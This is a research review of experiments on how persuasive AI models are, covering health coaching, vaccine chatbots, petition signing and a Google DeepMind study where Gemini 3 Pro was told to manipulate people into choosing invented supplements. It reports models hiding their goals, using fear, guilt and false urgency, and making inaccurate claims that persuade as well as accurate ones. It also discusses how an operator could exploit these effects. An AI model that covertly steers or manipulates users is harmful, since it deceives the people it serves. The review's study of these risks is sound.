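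Newer models are probably part of the explanation, but the evidence is indirect. In one version of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the AI was held to human length and speed, writing about 55 words per message instead of 294 and taking about 92 seconds to reply. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the newest models didn't win mainly by choosing better arguments, because then they should have kept some of their lead.

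Even this slowed-down AI had an effect of roughly 10 points, about twice that of ordinary online workers. The GPT-3-era models in the smoking-ban experiment only matched laypeople. This suggests that newer models are more persuasive, although they also held a conversation, while the older ones wrote one fixed message.

The platform may also have held people back, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A professional with a library of ready-made answers might write much faster.

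### The number of factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it presented more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and people.

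Participants' ratings fit this account. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only 7.

However, the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and slowing the AI changed the length and timing of its messages as well as their content. In the bowel-cancer trial, the chatbot wrote 1,226 words on average, nearly twice the length of the single messages, with no detectable benefit. The single messages also relied more on social norms, such as responsibility to one's family, than on facts. More words don't always mean more claims, but the trial offers little evidence that volume alone persuades people about their health.

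Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of false claims was also almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their conversation partner had made things up. A seller with few honest arguments for a supplement could therefore still benefit from a model that produces claims quickly.

### Conversation

Direct tests have not shown a clear advantage for conversations over fixed messages, even though a conversation lets the persuader answer objections. In the bowel-cancer trial, the chatbot's lead over the single AI message was 0.9 points for the stool test, which could easily be chance. The trial was too small to show that the two were equally effective.

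Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two experiments with about 1,800 people each, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on teachers expressing their own views in class. It used either a generic message, a message tailored to the reader, a conversation in which it argued directly, or a conversation in the style of a motivational interview. All four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. Neither kind of conversation was clearly better than the generic message, although the experiments could have detected a difference of 2 points.

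Health chatbots may not yet be a fair test of motivational interviewing. The bowel-cancer chatbot behaved more like an informed adviser than a counsellor. It explored practical details in 80% of its turns and taught facts in 65%, but rarely discussed the person's values. Sehgal and colleagues describe another trial in which a three-minute chatbot conversation about the HPV vaccine did no better than a public health factsheet.

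These experiments may miss the main commercial advantage of conversation, that it holds people's attention. Participants had to spend three minutes with the bowel-cancer material in either version, but those with the chatbot chose to stay about three minutes longer than those with the single AI message. Outside a paid study, many people would skim a 642-word leaflet or never open it, whereas someone who uses a coaching app has already chosen to talk to it.

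### Tailoring

Older research found that tailoring adds a small amount to a message's effect. A language model can tailor extensively at almost no cost. In the bowel-cancer trial, for example, GPT-4.1 presented screening to a conservative man of 48 as an act of self-reliance and a way to protect his family. The trial had no untailored AI message, so it can't show how much the personal details contributed.

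In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4's tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than its generic one. The evidence for tailoring was stronger in the only study in the Hölbling collection that tailored the AI's arguments, which Sehgal and colleagues cite. When GPT-4 had basic demographic information about people, it was more likely than human opponents to change their minds in online debates. Both studies concerned politics, where a few demographic facts may not help much in predicting which argument will work.

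*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports mixed results for health. GPT-4 wrote advertisements for flu vaccination and smartwatches, tailored to people high or low in conscientiousness or in openness to new experiences. In the first study, with 189 people in China, tailoring worked for only one of the four combinations of topic and trait. Conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for them more strongly than less conscientious people did, by about 0.7.

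Tailoring had changed the content of some messages as well as their style. The smartwatch advertisement for open-minded people praised creativity and left out most of the watch's features. When the researchers fixed the main selling points in advance, matching worked for more traits and topics, though these results are also based only on ratings.

Whatever their personality, readers also tended to prefer the vaccine advertisement written for practical, traditional people. An operator might gain as much by finding the one message that works best overall as by writing a different one for each user. A coach with months of records on someone's eating, mood and setbacks could tailor messages far more closely than any of these experiments did. But more data doesn't guarantee a better message. Participants in the weight-loss study complained that GPT-3.5's messages were too focused on their data.

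### Labels

If people distrust AI, labeling a message as AI-written might make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as importing prescription drugs. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it.

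The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. The shift differed by only 0.1 points between readers who saw the AI label and readers who saw no label. Messages labeled as AI-written persuaded older people somewhat less than messages labeled as human-written. The 2024 experiment used obscure policies on which few people had firm opinions, so labels might matter more for a personal decision.

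Labels affect how people judge health information. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans real CDC posts on topics such as skin cancer and antibiotics. When a label attributed the posts to AI, readers rated them 0.18 points less credible on a seven-point scale and answered fewer questions about them correctly. The researchers describe this as 17% less learning, but their statistics correspond to a 17% fall in the odds of a correct answer. Readers got about 79% of the questions right overall, so the drop is only about three percentage points. The label did not change how often they clicked for more information.

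These results are compatible, because a reader can think slightly less of a message and still be persuaded by it. An AI label would probably have even less effect in a coaching app, whose users already know they are talking to a machine. Neither experiment's label indicated that the author might profit from the advice, which is what users of the weight-loss app would most need to know.

Hiding the use of AI can also reduce trust in an operator, but only if someone finds out. Some participants in the CDC experiment were told only afterwards that the agency had supposedly used AI without saying so. They rated it half a point less trustworthy, on the same seven-point scale, than people who had seen the label from the start. That risk might discourage a company that cares about its reputation.

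## Do model-written messages change what people do?

The few studies that measured what people did after an AI tried to persuade them had very different results. A short conversation with a model can get many more people to sign a petition a few minutes later. Conversations about vaccinating a child, and AI coaching that lasts weeks, have mostly had effects too small for researchers to detect.

### Three minutes about a vaccine

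In spring 2025, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada for *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025). Each had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, had not received it. On average, the parents rated their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

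The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups and ran the experiment about a week after this first survey. One group saw no message. Another read their own government's material on the vaccine, which was about 600 words long. The other two groups chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers instructed it to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for hesitating. For one group, it replied in its usual style, often with paragraphs and bullet points, while for the other it wrote at most three conversational sentences at a time. Parents spent at least three minutes reading or chatting.

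The table compares each group with the parents who saw no message. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Government leaflet | Chatbot, usual style | Chatbot, short replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention immediately afterwards | +13.5 points (*d* = 0.53) | +12.1 points (*d* = 0.48) | +8.4 points (*d* = 0.33) |
| Intention after 15 days | +6.1 points | +3.3 points* | +3.8 points |
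| Intention after 45 days | +5.9 points | +3.7 points* | +3.0 points* |
| Reported vaccination by 45 days (odds ratio) | 1.57* | 1.72* | 1.14* |

The HPV leaflet did about as well as the usual chatbot and better than the one with short replies. But in the bowel-cancer trial, a similar chatbot beat an expert leaflet at encouraging stool tests. The leaflets may explain part of the difference, since the bowel-cancer leaflet set out both the benefits and harms of screening, while one of the American sources for the HPV material is a page called "Reasons to Get Vaccinated".

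All three effects on intention shrank by more than half within 45 days, and only the leaflet's was still detectable. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the leaflet's effect was more durable, but the evidence for this is weak. After 45 days the leaflet led the usual chatbot by only 2.2 points, well within the range of chance, and the chatbot's own effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

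None of the messages detectably increased vaccination, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful increase. Only 82 parents reported by day 45 that their child had been vaccinated. For the usual chatbot, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.89, a slight fall, to 3.31, a large rise. If behaviour shifts by about half as much as intention, as in earlier research, the immediate gains in intention would correspond to odds ratios of roughly 1.4 to 1.7, close to those observed. The results therefore fit the usual pattern, in which behaviour changes less than intention, at least as well as they fit no effect.

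More parents dropped out of the two chatbot groups, where 39 and 33 opened the second survey but left before giving their main answer, compared with 11 in the no-message group and 9 in the leaflet group. Across the trial, parents who did not finish had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start. The researchers estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each parent, but this would overstate the chatbots' effect if the conversation itself had put people off. Reluctant people can leave even more easily outside a paid study.

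Parents found the usual chatbot more empathetic than the leaflet and chose to spend about 70 seconds longer with it. But they tended to end with lower intention to vaccinate when the conversation had more personal empathy, and with higher intention when it had more evidence or more references to trusted experts. Empathy may not have caused the lower intention, since the chatbot may have responded with more empathy to parents who raised more objections.

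Longer access may have a larger effect. Sehgal and colleagues describe a trial in Chinese schools in which parents could consult a language-model chatbot whenever they wanted for two weeks. These parents were substantially more likely to book or obtain the HPV vaccine for their child than parents who received nothing. This is the clearest evidence here that a model can change a real health decision, although it is easier to outperform no intervention than a good leaflet.

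In two other Chinese trials, simpler chatbots increased pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing. Those chatbots were used within organised health services, which may have made it easier for people to act on the advice. A commercial AI coach that links to a shop could also make its advice easier to act on.

### Signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did immediately after a conversation with an AI model. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 about a real petition. The petitions covered subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs.

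The researchers instructed the model to persuade people to sign without revealing that aim, so it was steering them in the same sense as the weight-loss app. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. After the chat, participants could sign by opening a separate web page and entering their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. When they could switch the money they had raised to another charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with that organisation.

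The second experiment tested strategies designed to prompt action, which may explain part of its larger effect. They can't explain all of it, because both experiments included a version in which the model argued mainly from facts about the issue, and its effect also rose, from about 12 points to 16. The second experiment also replaced two of the eight petitions and used a partly different set of models.

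Signing changed more than opinions did. In the second experiment, average support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 on the standardised scale. The 19.7-point rise in signing is equivalent to at least 0.44 on that scale, though the exact figure depends on how many people would have signed anyway. This reverses the usual pattern, in which behaviour changes less than attitudes. A study that measured only attitudes would have greatly underestimated this model's influence on what people did.

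### Changing minds and prompting action

Versions of the AI that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight strategies, and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

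These correlations are weak evidence on their own. Eight or fifteen data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the eight strategies differed little in their effect on signing. The results for factual information are more convincing.

In the first experiment, the versions people said they learned most from also changed attitudes most (correlation 0.87), but these ratings had no detectable relationship with signing the petition (−0.15). Telling the model to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but made almost no difference to signing. In the second experiment, this approach was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures.

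In the earlier contests between AI and expert persuaders, the AI's many factual claims may have helped it change opinions about policy, but a model may not need as many to get people to act.

The most effective strategy for getting people to act let the model combine all the tested techniques, and it raised signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments by 20.6. The model could also appeal to emotion, describe the participant as someone who acts on their values, or ask how they would feel if they did nothing. Every strategy raised signing, and the best and worst differed by only 7.5 points. An operator might therefore gain more by getting more people to talk to the model than by finding the best technique.

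The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. The analysis was exploratory, but the researchers checked that the pattern did not arise simply because supporters had little room to become more supportive.

These findings appear to conflict with O'Keefe's comparison of message experiments, in which the version with the larger effect on attitudes usually had the larger effect on behaviour too. One difference is that anyone who already agrees with a petition can sign it immediately, so the model can succeed without changing any opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not measure intention, which was a better guide to behaviour than attitudes were in O'Keefe's comparison. Their results are a reason to distrust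 rankings of AI persuaders based on attitudes, but they do not show whether intention would have predicted who signed.

### Coaching people who already want to act

People who use a health coach often resemble the petition's existing supporters. Users of the weight-loss app already want to lose weight, so the operator may only have to present the supplement as the obvious next step. A user who wants to follow a dangerous diet may need no persuasion, only encouragement and a plan. But if a user is content with their medicine, a coach would first have to change their mind about it.

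Plans and commitments are also ordinary coaching techniques. A reviewer who read the conversations might not be suspicious of a coach that asked a user to choose a day to start taking a supplement, even if taking it would harm the user.

The HPV trial's results are consistent with this distinction. Most parents in the trial began with little intention to vaccinate. The chatbots raised that intention but did not make parents detectably more likely to donate to an immunisation charity or click a link to book an appointment. However, the trial did not test the distinction directly, because its chatbots were instructed to encourage vaccination, not donations or clicks.

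Signing a petition is still a poor model of dieting. It takes a few minutes, costs nothing and can be done on the same screen while the conversation is fresh. A person on a diet has to keep choosing to follow it several times a day, often while hungry and away from the app, and family members may notice and object. The only task in the petition experiments that required much effort was clicking up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation. The AI increased this by 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded from the analysis.

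Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether their results extend to higher-stakes behaviour such as vaccination or dieting. For now, the results are most relevant to harmful acts a user can complete during the conversation, such as ordering a product, starting a subscription or cancelling an appointment. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, in which participants chose between fictitious supplements, test that kind of act more closely.

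Paying participants to talk to the AI secured their attention, which may also have inflated the effects. Some may have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. A coaching app doesn't pay its users, but it has their attention when they come to it for help.

### Weeks with an AI coach

Few trials have tested whether a language model can influence people repeatedly, as a coach has to. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* covers 13 studies published up to April 2026. Only three measured activity objectively, and two of those followed people over a sustained period.

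One of the two studies tested Bloom, an iPhone app with an AI coach called Beebo. Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, randomly assigned 54 adults to the full app or to a version without a language model. Both versions let people make weekly plans, sent them reminders and showed a garden that grew as they completed their activities. In the full app, Beebo also discussed people's goals, adjusted their plans and wrote personalised notifications. The trial lasted four weeks, and participants' Apple Watches recorded their activity.

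Across both groups, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the trial, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 36% to 72%. But the estimated gain in steps was 692 a day smaller in the group with Beebo than in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-reported activity rose by nearly the same amount in both groups.

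Beebo may have affected people's beliefs and attention more than their activity. Among people who had Beebo, belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 in the other group. People with Beebo also spent 5.6 times as long in the app, but the extra time did not measurably increase their exercise during the trial. The researchers did not test the differences in belief and app time for statistical significance.

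The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Jörke and colleagues estimate that doing so would have required hundreds of participants. Activity also appeared to decline less from week to week among people with Beebo, but this difference was not statistically significant either. If the difference is real, it could mean a coach is better at sustaining behaviour than at starting it.

Beebo was also designed not to push people. One participant said it was "talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan, and another complained that it accepted whatever they proposed. A coach whose operator told it to sell something or encourage more extreme behaviour might act very differently. Bloom is therefore better evidence about a gentle, well-meant coach than about the most persuasive one possible.

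The longest trial lasted six months and compared AI exercise partners with human ones. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes the participants as mostly young adults who walked about 7,000 steps a day on average. According to the review, 280 people took part, and those with human partners walked more than those with AI partners. The AI partners did not increase walking overall compared with the control group. More than half of the participants dropped out, so the results may not represent everyone who started.

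Participants nonetheless formed a stronger working alliance with the AI partners than with the human ones. In interviews, they said that human partners held them accountable and that the AI gave them steady support. So a user can find an AI helpful and reliable without exercising more. The trial did not test whether that trust would make the user more likely to buy a product the AI recommended.

The third study, which randomly assigned 66 adults to a humorous chatbot, a chatbot without humour or a control group, had a more positive result. The humorous chatbot increased step counts compared with both other groups, apparently because people engaged with it more. The chatbot without humour did no better than the control. This suggests that style can affect behaviour, but the study was small and did not fully report how participants were assigned or how many dropped out.

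### Better messages, similar behaviour

Language models can copy a person's writing style as well as use their personal details. *The Effect of AI-based Linguistically Tailored Health Messages on Plant-Based Lunch Choices* reports a two-week trial with 587 people aged 13 to 16 in Britain and Ireland. Some received factual health messages that a model had rewritten to imitate how they write. Others received untailored health messages, both kinds in turn, or no messages.

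Teenagers who received messages, tailored or not, increasingly chose plant-based lunches compared with those who received none. The effect was small, with an odds ratio of 1.06 for the change over time. Tailoring added almost nothing, and the data were about eight times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. But in the second week, teenagers rated the tailored messages as more relevant and personal, and liked their source more. If the researchers had relied on ratings, they would probably have concluded that tailoring worked.

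Other field studies have measured only such ratings. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) sent people a daily message about physical activity for four weeks. Of the 93 who enrolled, 54 completed at least one daily assessment. Each day, the study's app randomly chose one of five methods to produce the message. Some used fixed templates written by psychologists, while others used GPT-4 Turbo to respond to what the person had written about their day.

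Participants found the model's messages more helpful, especially when the messages acknowledged what the participants had written. In some versions, a separate algorithm used earlier ratings to learn which type of message to send, such as one about the benefits of exercise or one about the harms of inactivity. Adding this algorithm to the language model did not make the messages more helpful.

An operator who wanted to sell a supplement could train the same kind of algorithm on purchases instead of ratings. This study's result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from a small group and only four types of message. A company with thousands of users would have far more data to learn from.

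Although the messages were popular, a companion paper on the same study, *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), found only small and uncertain changes in motivation among participants who completed surveys both before and after. Messages about the downsides of inactivity received lower ratings than those about the benefits of exercise. Lower ratings don't make these messages less effective, because people may dislike a warning and still act on it.

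Preference studies are easier to run, so they can be much larger. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 632 people compared messages from human experts with those from a model trained on a theory of behaviour change. When the messages matched the reader's readiness to exercise, 68% preferred the model's. This is good evidence that people like such messages, but it doesn't show that the messages would lead them to exercise more.

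### What older chatbots achieved

Researchers have tested older chatbots more thoroughly than language models. The older chatbots usually matched what a person typed to a limited set of topics and chose a prepared reply. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) cites a review of 19 trials in which these chatbots increased walking by an average of 735 steps a day. Language models can converse more flexibly, but the trials so far do not show that this leads people to exercise more.

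Trial results for health chatbots vary by behaviour. In *Natural Language Processing Chatbot–Based Interventions for Improvement of Diet, Physical Activity*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found seven randomised trials of chatbots that accepted free text or speech, all published between 2013 and 2022. Results for diet and physical activity were inconsistent among adults, and there was no evidence of a benefit for children. Both trials on smoking showed an improvement.

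Smokers who enrol in such a trial may already want to quit, which would fit the pattern of mobilisation in the petition experiments. But the two smoking trials started with 513 and 401 participants and lost 55% and 28% of them, and Chen and colleagues judged one of the trials to have a high risk of bias. Both trials also tested older chatbots, so they can't show how well a current language model would help people quit or encourage people to start smoking.

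Some of the most impressive results come from studies without a comparison group. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes a 12-week study of Paola, a virtual coach built on IBM's Watson system. Participants were active for about 110 more minutes a week and greatly improved their diets. But people who join a health study often change their behaviour anyway. In the Bloom trial, the group without an AI coach also became much more active. Without that group, researchers might have credited the AI coach, Beebo, for the increase in activity among its users.

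The benefits also tend to fade. Potel and Kumashiro (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, found short-term improvements in activity and diet across several studies, but mixed results for lasting or clinically important changes. In a ten-week pilot they describe, a simple digital coach increased physical activity, but the gains did not last when people used it on their own. Hardly any research has examined people who ask a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT for coaching, although many now do.

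Weight and blood sugar are harder to change than a rating, and fewer studies measure them. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* rates the evidence for chatbots and generative AI as much weaker than the evidence for structured digital treatment programmes, because most studies are small, short, non-randomised or mainly technical. The Paola study, for instance, had only 31 participants.

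*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports a larger, year-long trial of diabetes prevention in 368 people. Half used an app that sent daily personalised notifications, and half joined a programme led by human coaches. In the app group, 12.6% met a combined target for weight loss and physical activity, compared with 12.4% in the human-led group. Among participants whose blood sugar was in the range that signals a risk of diabetes, 26.9% in each group achieved a meaningful reduction.

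In the trial, 93% of the app group started their programme and 64% completed it, compared with 83% and 50% of those assigned to human coaches. An automated coach could therefore influence more people than a human coach even if it is no more persuasive, because more people start and complete its programme. The trial didn't test conversations with a language model, and because everyone was offered a programme, it can't show how much either one improved people's health.

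## What happens when a model is told to steer a health choice?

Almost all the health trials so far have used AI models to try to improve people's health. The experiment most like the weight-loss app, whose coach secretly promotes a supplement, is the health part of a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues. Its 3,189 participants in Britain, the United States and India chose between two supplements, many after talking to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025.

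When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, it changed more people's minds than a set of one-sided reviews did, but it did not detectably increase the number who gave up money to try a supplement. Without that instruction, the model did no better than the reviews, and on one measure it did worse.

### How the experiment worked

Participants thought they were testing a new AI health platform. Each chose a topic from sleep, digestion and inflammation, then read short descriptions of two supplements the researchers had invented. In every pair, one supplement was stronger or faster but riskier, and the other was gentler. For example, the stronger sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning. The gentler one took at least an hour and had few side effects.

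Participants marked their preference between two supplements on a scale from 0 (entirely for one) to 100 (entirely for the other). The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups and tried to move each person towards one of the supplements.

The control group read six short reviews, supposedly from a focus group. Three praised the promoted supplement and three criticised its rival. The second group chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to argue for the promoted supplement. The third group chatted with the same model, but it was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as exaggerating dangers, making false promises or creating a false sense of urgency. Neither version disclosed its goal.

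Afterwards, participants marked their preference again. They could give up some or all of their bonus payment for a trial of the supplement they had chosen. A fifth of the bonus bought three days' supply, and the whole bonus bought seven. They could also ask to consult a health adviser about the supplement. The trials and the supplements did not exist, and the researchers debriefed participants at the end.

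### Changing a preference

The researchers counted a switch in preference when someone who initially preferred the other supplement reached or crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted a stronger preference when someone who was neutral or already preferred the promoted supplement moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A person who started at 60, for example, had to reach 80.

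| Outcome | Reviews | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 234 of 505 (46.3%) | 197 of 484 (40.7%) | 271 of 492 (55.1%) |
| Preferred it more strongly | 315 of 546 (57.7%) | 300 of 600 (50.0%) | 333 of 567 (58.7%) |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 102 of 1,051 (9.7%) | 107 of 1,079 (9.9%) | 117 of 1,059 (11.0%) |
| Asked to consult a health adviser | 214 of 1,051 (20.4%) | 228 of 1,079 (21.1%) | 227 of 1,059 (21.4%) |

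Among people who initially preferred the other supplement, the model told to manipulate persuaded about 9 percentage points more to switch than the reviews did. The odds ratio was 1.42 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.82), and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The standardised effect was small, at about 0.19. Among people who were neutral or already agreed, the model had no detectable advantage (odds ratio 1.04).

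The model given only a goal strengthened the preferences of 50.0% of the people who were neutral or already agreed, compared with 57.7% for the reviews (odds ratio 0.73, 0.58 to 0.93). It also persuaded fewer people to switch than the reviews did, though that difference could be due to chance.

These figures show how many people crossed a threshold, but not how far they moved. Someone who went from 49 to 50 could count as a switch, while someone who went from 5 to 45 would not. The extra switches could therefore have come from people whose initial preference was only slight.

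### Buying the supplement

Of the people who talked to the model told to manipulate, 11.0% gave up bonus money for a trial, compared with 9.7% of those who read the reviews. This difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 1.16, interval 0.87 to 1.53). People who talked to the model given only a goal gave up the money about as often as those who read the reviews (odds ratio 1.02).

A difference that could be due to chance could also be real. The uncertainty in a difference between two percentages depends on the percentages and the sizes of the groups:

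standard error = √(0.110 × 0.890 ÷ 1,059 + 0.097 × 0.903 ÷ 1,051) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

The observed difference was 1.3 points. Its 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors either side, runs from roughly 1 fewer buyer per hundred people to 4 more.

An experiment of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of buyers from 9.7% to about 13.6%, a 40% increase. If the model had increased the number of buyers by 20%, the experiment would have missed it about 70% of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1.3 points would have required about 8,000 people in each group instead of about 1,000.

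The results do make very large effects unlikely. For example, the odds ratio of 1.59 in the invented test of the weight-loss app is just above the top of this experiment's interval. However, the invented test compared the coach with a plain fact sheet, which would probably lead to fewer sales than one-sided reviews would.

The small difference in purchases is also about what we would expect from earlier research. Of everyone who talked to the model told to manipulate, 57% switched or strengthened their preference, compared with 52% of those who read the reviews. That is a standardised effect of about 0.11. Behaviour usually changes about half as much as intentions do, which here would raise the share of buyers from 9.7% to about 10.7%. This is only a rough check, because preferring one supplement to another is not the same as intending to buy it.

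That distinction also makes the purchase measure hard to interpret. The offer was for whichever supplement the participant had chosen, so someone could reject the model's advice and still count as a buyer. Conversely, if the model persuaded a likely buyer to choose the promoted supplement instead of its rival, the number of buyers would stay the same, but a company that sold only the promoted one would gain a customer. The figures may therefore understate how useful the model would be to that company.

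Asking to see a health adviser is an even less certain sign of harm. The researchers treated it as a commitment to the supplement, which it may have been for some participants. But a good adviser might also talk someone out of a risky product, so an operator with something to hide would probably prefer that users didn't ask for one. The three groups hardly differed on this measure.

### Finance and public policy

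The same study also tested Gemini 3 Pro on finance and policy. In the finance part, 3,309 people divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their choice. In the policy part, 3,603 people considered a proposal such as allowing the police to use live facial recognition. They could then agree to sign a petition or donate some of their bonus to a campaign group. The control groups read cards with one-sided arguments.

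The table compares the control group with the group whose model was told to manipulate. The odds ratio is in brackets.

| Outcome | Health | Public policy | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 46% → 55% (1.42) | 31% → 49% (2.10) | 35% → 65% (3.44) |
| Strengthened their view | 58% → 59% (1.04) | 47% → 56% (1.46) | 17% → 49% (4.76) |
| Gave up or staked money | 10% → 11% (1.16) | 12% → 15% (1.25) | 52% → 62% (1.52) |
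| Signed a petition or sought advice | 20% → 21% (1.07) | 34% → 40% (1.34) | 17% → 20% (1.20) |

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary of the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health. That is true of the odds ratios, which compare the model with the control group. But a larger share of people switched sides after talking to the model about supplements (55%) than about policy (49%). The odds ratio is lower for health because the supplement reviews given to the control group also changed many people's minds.

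If the reviews had persuaded only 31% of people to switch, as the policy cards did, the same 55% would have given an odds ratio of about 2.7, higher than the actual odds ratio for policy. The ranking therefore depends heavily on what the control groups read. This calculation doesn't prove that the model was as persuasive on health as on policy, because people may change their minds more readily about an unfamiliar supplement than about the police.

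The money results are even weaker evidence that people resist persuasion about health. Investing the bonus offered a chance of doubling it, while buying a trial meant giving up cash for a few days' supply of an unfamiliar product. More than half of the finance control group invested their bonus, so investing appealed to people even without the AI. The confidence intervals for the three money results also overlap.

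The choice of control group may also help explain why the AI's effect on petitions was smaller here than in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The model told to manipulate increased the share of participants who agreed to sign by about 7 percentage points, compared with 13 and 20 in those experiments. Their control group chatted about a neutral topic, while the control group in this study read one-sided arguments about the policy. The petition in this study also matched each participant's final view, so someone could reject the model's argument and still sign.

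### Why the model did less well on health

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have been unusually persuasive because they seemed to come from ordinary users. The control groups in the other two parts read analysts' opinions or summaries of search results. A personal account of a good night's sleep may be more appealing than an analyst's view of a fund. Participants also knew only what the researchers had told them about the supplements, so the six reviews made up much of their information.

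But the study can't show how persuasive the reviews were, because it had no control group that saw nothing. Some people would have given a different score the second time even without reading anything, especially if they started near the middle of the scale. So the experiment measures how much more the model changed preferences than the reviews did, but not the full effect of either.

The model's performance was probably also part of the problem. Participants rated it on a five-point scale, and their average ratings were much worse for health than for the other subjects.

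| Participants' view of the model | Health | Public policy | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 2.8 and 3.3 | 4.3 and 4.4 | 4.1 and 4.2 |
| Helpful | 2.7 and 3.2 | 4.3 and 4.2 | 3.9 and 4.1 |
| Repetitive | 4.3 and 4.0 | 3.2 and 3.3 | 3.9 and 3.9 |

The first number in each pair is for the model given only a goal and the second is for the model told to manipulate.

The researchers think the model's built-in health safeguards may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would make the conversation dull. They did not test this by changing the safeguards, and King says the company tests safeguards on model outputs separately.

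The model may have had little to say about the supplements. It could draw on real debates when discussing policing, and on general knowledge about inflation and diversification when discussing investments, even when the fund was fictitious. For an invented sleep tablet, it had only a few lines of description. If this lack of material made it less persuasive, the same model might do better with a real supplement, which would have a real ingredient and studies it could cite selectively.

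The study's results could mean that safeguards made Gemini 3 Pro less persuasive, that the reviews were very good, or both. If safeguards weakened the model's persuasion, an operator might get stronger results from a model with weaker safeguards. If the quality of the reviews alone explains the results, there is little reason to think that Gemini 3 Pro was especially poor at persuading people about health.

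A dishonest seller can already publish fake reviews at little cost, so the relevant measure of misuse is the extra harm a model makes possible, which researchers call uplift. A persuasive control group helps measure this. Compared with that group, the model that was told to manipulate people persuaded 9 percentage points more of those who had preferred the other supplement, with no detectable increase in purchases. The experiment did not test combining the model with fake reviews, although a seller could give an AI coach such reviews to quote.

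### Using manipulative tactics and succeeding

Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's tendency to manipulate by having another language model check each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. They did this only for the public policy conversations, because they had checked the judging model's accuracy only on that subject.

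The model told to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies. The model given only a goal, and no instruction to manipulate, did so in 8.8%. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and maligning another group of people.

In separate conversations where another AI played the participant, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%. When the researchers asked the model to help the simulated participant reach a decision, only 1.9% of its replies contained a tactic. Giving the model a side to argue for may be enough to make it more manipulative, even if the operator never asks it to manipulate anyone.

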